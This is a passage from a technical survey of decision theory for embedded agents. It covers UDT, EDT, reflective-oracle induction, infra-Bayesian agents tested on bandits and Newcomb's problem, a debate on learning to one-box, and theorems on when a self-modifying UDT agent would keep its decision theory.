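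A Nash equilibrium also falls short of what UDT's supporters want, because twins in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma don't cooperate in equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gets this cooperation by having the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole world, including the agent, and its prior favors worlds with short descriptions. A world where two players run the same program takes less code to describe than one where they run different programs, so the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar players will do.

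Suppose the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p* if the agent cooperates, and with probability *q* if the agent defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*q*, so the agent cooperates if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one half. For an exact twin, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. This is EDT, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, and it has EDT's known difficulties with actions the agent almost never takes and with counterfactual mugging.

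Results like these assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a forecaster can succeed under a weaker assumption. For example, every second bit of an infinite sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that favors hypotheses with short descriptions, can fail to learn this rule. A version with a reflective oracle learns it, because its hypotheses may refer to its own forecasts. One hypothesis applies the rule to the repeated bits and copies the forecaster's probabilities for all the others.

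The forecaster's total score can trail this hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. The two differ only on the repeated bits. If the description takes 20 bits, including a constant overhead, the forecaster can give the correct repeated bit a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times. The forecaster therefore learns the rule without modeling the rest of the sequence.

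### Infra-Bayesianism and Newcomb's problem

Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for making decisions with partial knowledge of this kind. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced it in 2020 for agents that cannot fully model a world that contains them. Such an agent has a set of probability distributions but doesn't assign a probability to each one being right. It evaluates each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, then picks the policy with the highest such value.

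In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this type. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. The worst case is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always pulls the second, even if the first has paid more often so far.

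For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability *p* of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). If α is 1, this is simply *p*, and if α is 0.5, the predictor is guessing. The policy's expected payoff in dollars is

10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − *p*).

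This increases with *p* if α is above 0.55, in which case the agent should always one-box. At an accuracy of 90%, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. At 50%, one-boxing earns $5 and two-boxing earns $6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

This is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism itself. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn, and there is no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to handle. The agent one-boxes because it compares policies using a formula that already connects the prediction to the policy. This is UDT's idea of choosing policies, but the hard part is working out that connection, and here the agent is given it. Aryal and colleagues argue that EDT one-boxes for the wrong reason, but an experiment in which both theories recommend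 the same action cannot show this.

The worst-case rule matters more in another of their tests, where the higher-reward arm may be a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000. In one condition, 99% of worlds had the trap, but an ordinary Bayesian agent started by believing only 1% did. Its median regret, the shortfall from the best policy, was about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

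The same caution could make an agent fail the five-and-ten problem. If taking the $10 yields nothing under one distribution in its set, the worst case for that action is $0. The agent then takes the $5 and never learns that taking the $10 is better, like the agent misled by Garrabrant's rich trader.

Infra-Bayesianism is also connected to UDT through how it handles observations. When an observation rules out some possibilities, an ordinary Bayesian agent discards them, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps their expected value as a constant and adds it to the value of the remaining possibilities. In counterfactual mugging, the $5,000 expected from heads therefore still counts in favor of paying after the coin has landed tails.

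This reproduces UDT's answer only if the constant can differ between policies. The update also includes a rescaling step. If the agent has one distribution for each policy and rescales each policy separately, this step removes the $5,000 and the agent refuses to pay. Aryal and colleagues did not test counterfactual mugging.

### Does repeated play rescue one-boxing?

An agent that is not told how its predictor works has to learn this from experience. In a forum discussion, Demski and a supporter of this learning approach debated whether such an agent would one-box in ASP. Suppose the same predictor returns every round and fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round, so the agent one-boxes unless it values money in the next round less than a thousandth as much as money now.

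Demski objected that there may be a last round. If the agent expects no more problems of this kind, it has no future reward to protect, so it takes both boxes. Even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. The agent then has nothing to protect in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning can apply to earlier rounds, so the agent can lose many of them.

The supporter answered that an agent which cares very little about the future is right to take both boxes, because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski agreed, provided the predictor's first guess doesn't depend on what the agent is like. But a predictor that has the agent's source code and has learned from similar cases could be right in the first round. An agent disposed to one-box would then earn more in that round, so caring little about the future doesn't justify taking both boxes.

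The supporter doubted that the predictor could be so reliable if the agent is much more powerful, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to. He suggested that it could instead decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. It might learn to do this by first practising on smaller problems and treating each as a one-off.

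The supporter then described a set-up in which an agent could learn this. Each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and simulates it. The simulation succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that takes too much computation for the predictor. Otherwise, the opaque box may stay empty. The agent can learn the partial hypothesis that the opaque box will be full if it runs no such programs and takes only that box. This hypothesis guarantees it $1 million. A hypothesis that describes exactly how the predictor responds to each state guarantees only $1,000, because it doesn't predict which state the agent will be in. The agent therefore learns to one-box and not to simulate the predictor.

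This seems to answer the objection about the last round, since the reward for one-boxing comes in the same round. But the agent must have learned the hypothesis earlier, which is impossible if it meets a predictor only once. The method also fails in the variants of ASP where the agent has to simulate the predictor to take part. Counterfactual mugging is harder still because, as the supporter acknowledged, an agent can hardly learn Omega's rule from experience.

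### When UDT would choose a successor like itself

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch several theorems about when a UDT agent would keep its decision theory. They consider agents that can modify themselves, and each modification forces the agent to give a certain response to a certain observation. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits.

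The simplest theorem shows that UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair. In a fair world, any policy that includes self-modification has the same value as one that behaves identically without it.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, and no stage of the agent has to trust a later one. A realistic agent can't predict exactly what its later self will do, because it will have done more thinking by then. So they turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses one response at a time and is uncertain about its other responses.

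UDT 1.0 can have a good reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first press before the second, though it knows which press is which. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other press is red with probability *r*, pressing red is worth $5*r* and pressing green is worth $10(1 − *r*). It therefore presses red if *r* is above two thirds, although pressing green both times would earn more.

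One theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each separate action in that policy also looks at least as good. Combined with fairness, this assumption implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

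Their main theorem has the agent reason about its later choice. It makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification changes only one response, which must be to a different observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as performing the harmless double when the policy already contains the forced response.
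- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this will produce.
- **Faith in joint maximization.** The agent expects the later response that its own search for the best pair would select to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name now.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response it would choose on its own is also part of the best pair.

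The proof compares a self-modifying action with the best ordinary one:

1. By fairness, the modification is worth as much as its harmless double together with the forced later response.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and any response later.
3. By faith in joint maximization, that pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, together with whatever later response the joint search selects.
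4. By action coordination, the joint search selects the same response that UDT 1.0 would choose later anyway.
5. The agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so it gains nothing by forcing the response.

A variant in the appendix replaces the last two assumptions. It assumes instead that the agent trusts its later search for a single best response and is certain that knowing one of its responses would not change which other response is best.

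The weakest assumption is that the agent trusts itself to maximize. It must know, or overestimate, the value of its later action before it knows what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to a chess player who knows the value of her next move before she has found it. The proof also requires the agent's probabilities about its own probabilities to be reliable. Both requirements raise questions about logical uncertainty that these theorems leave open.

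A logical inductor's early beliefs are too poor to fill the gap. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it has worked out unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after these same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. For example, after 18 heads in 18 tosses, a prior that treats all biases as equally likely gives heads a probability of 95%, so the agent refuses to pay. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which ones it saw. UDT gives the right answer in both cases because it uses the evidence exactly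 when Omega does.

To do the same with calculations, the agent needs something it can treat as an observation. One option is its entire belief state, but a sentence describing all of a logical inductor's prices is too long for the inductor to have priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such sentences that make price changes look like ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further rules of this kind would allow a version of UDT 1.0 for logical uncertainty. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a poor version of UDT and no theorem about successors.

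Few of these works discuss the earlier problems by name, so most of the following entries are inferences from their assumptions.

| Framework | Five-and-ten | ASP | Logical coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles, with CDT agents | Yes, if the designer supplies a correct model of what each action leads to | Does not arise if agent and predictor share an oracle; returns if the predictor is weaker | No; the agent can compute the digit and then refuses to pay |
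| Infra-Bayesianism | Yes, if no distribution in the set wrongly makes the $10 look worse than the $5 | Yes in repeated play, if the agent can learn that one-boxing without costly simulation pays | Not shown; the agent would have to keep counting the other parity after calculating the digit |
| UDT 1.0 and 1.1 in *Understanding Trust* | Assumed; the theorems need sensible values for actions the agent does not take | Not covered; the payoff depends on how the agent thinks, which breaks the fairness assumption | Conjectured only; it needs a suitable prior over mathematical facts |
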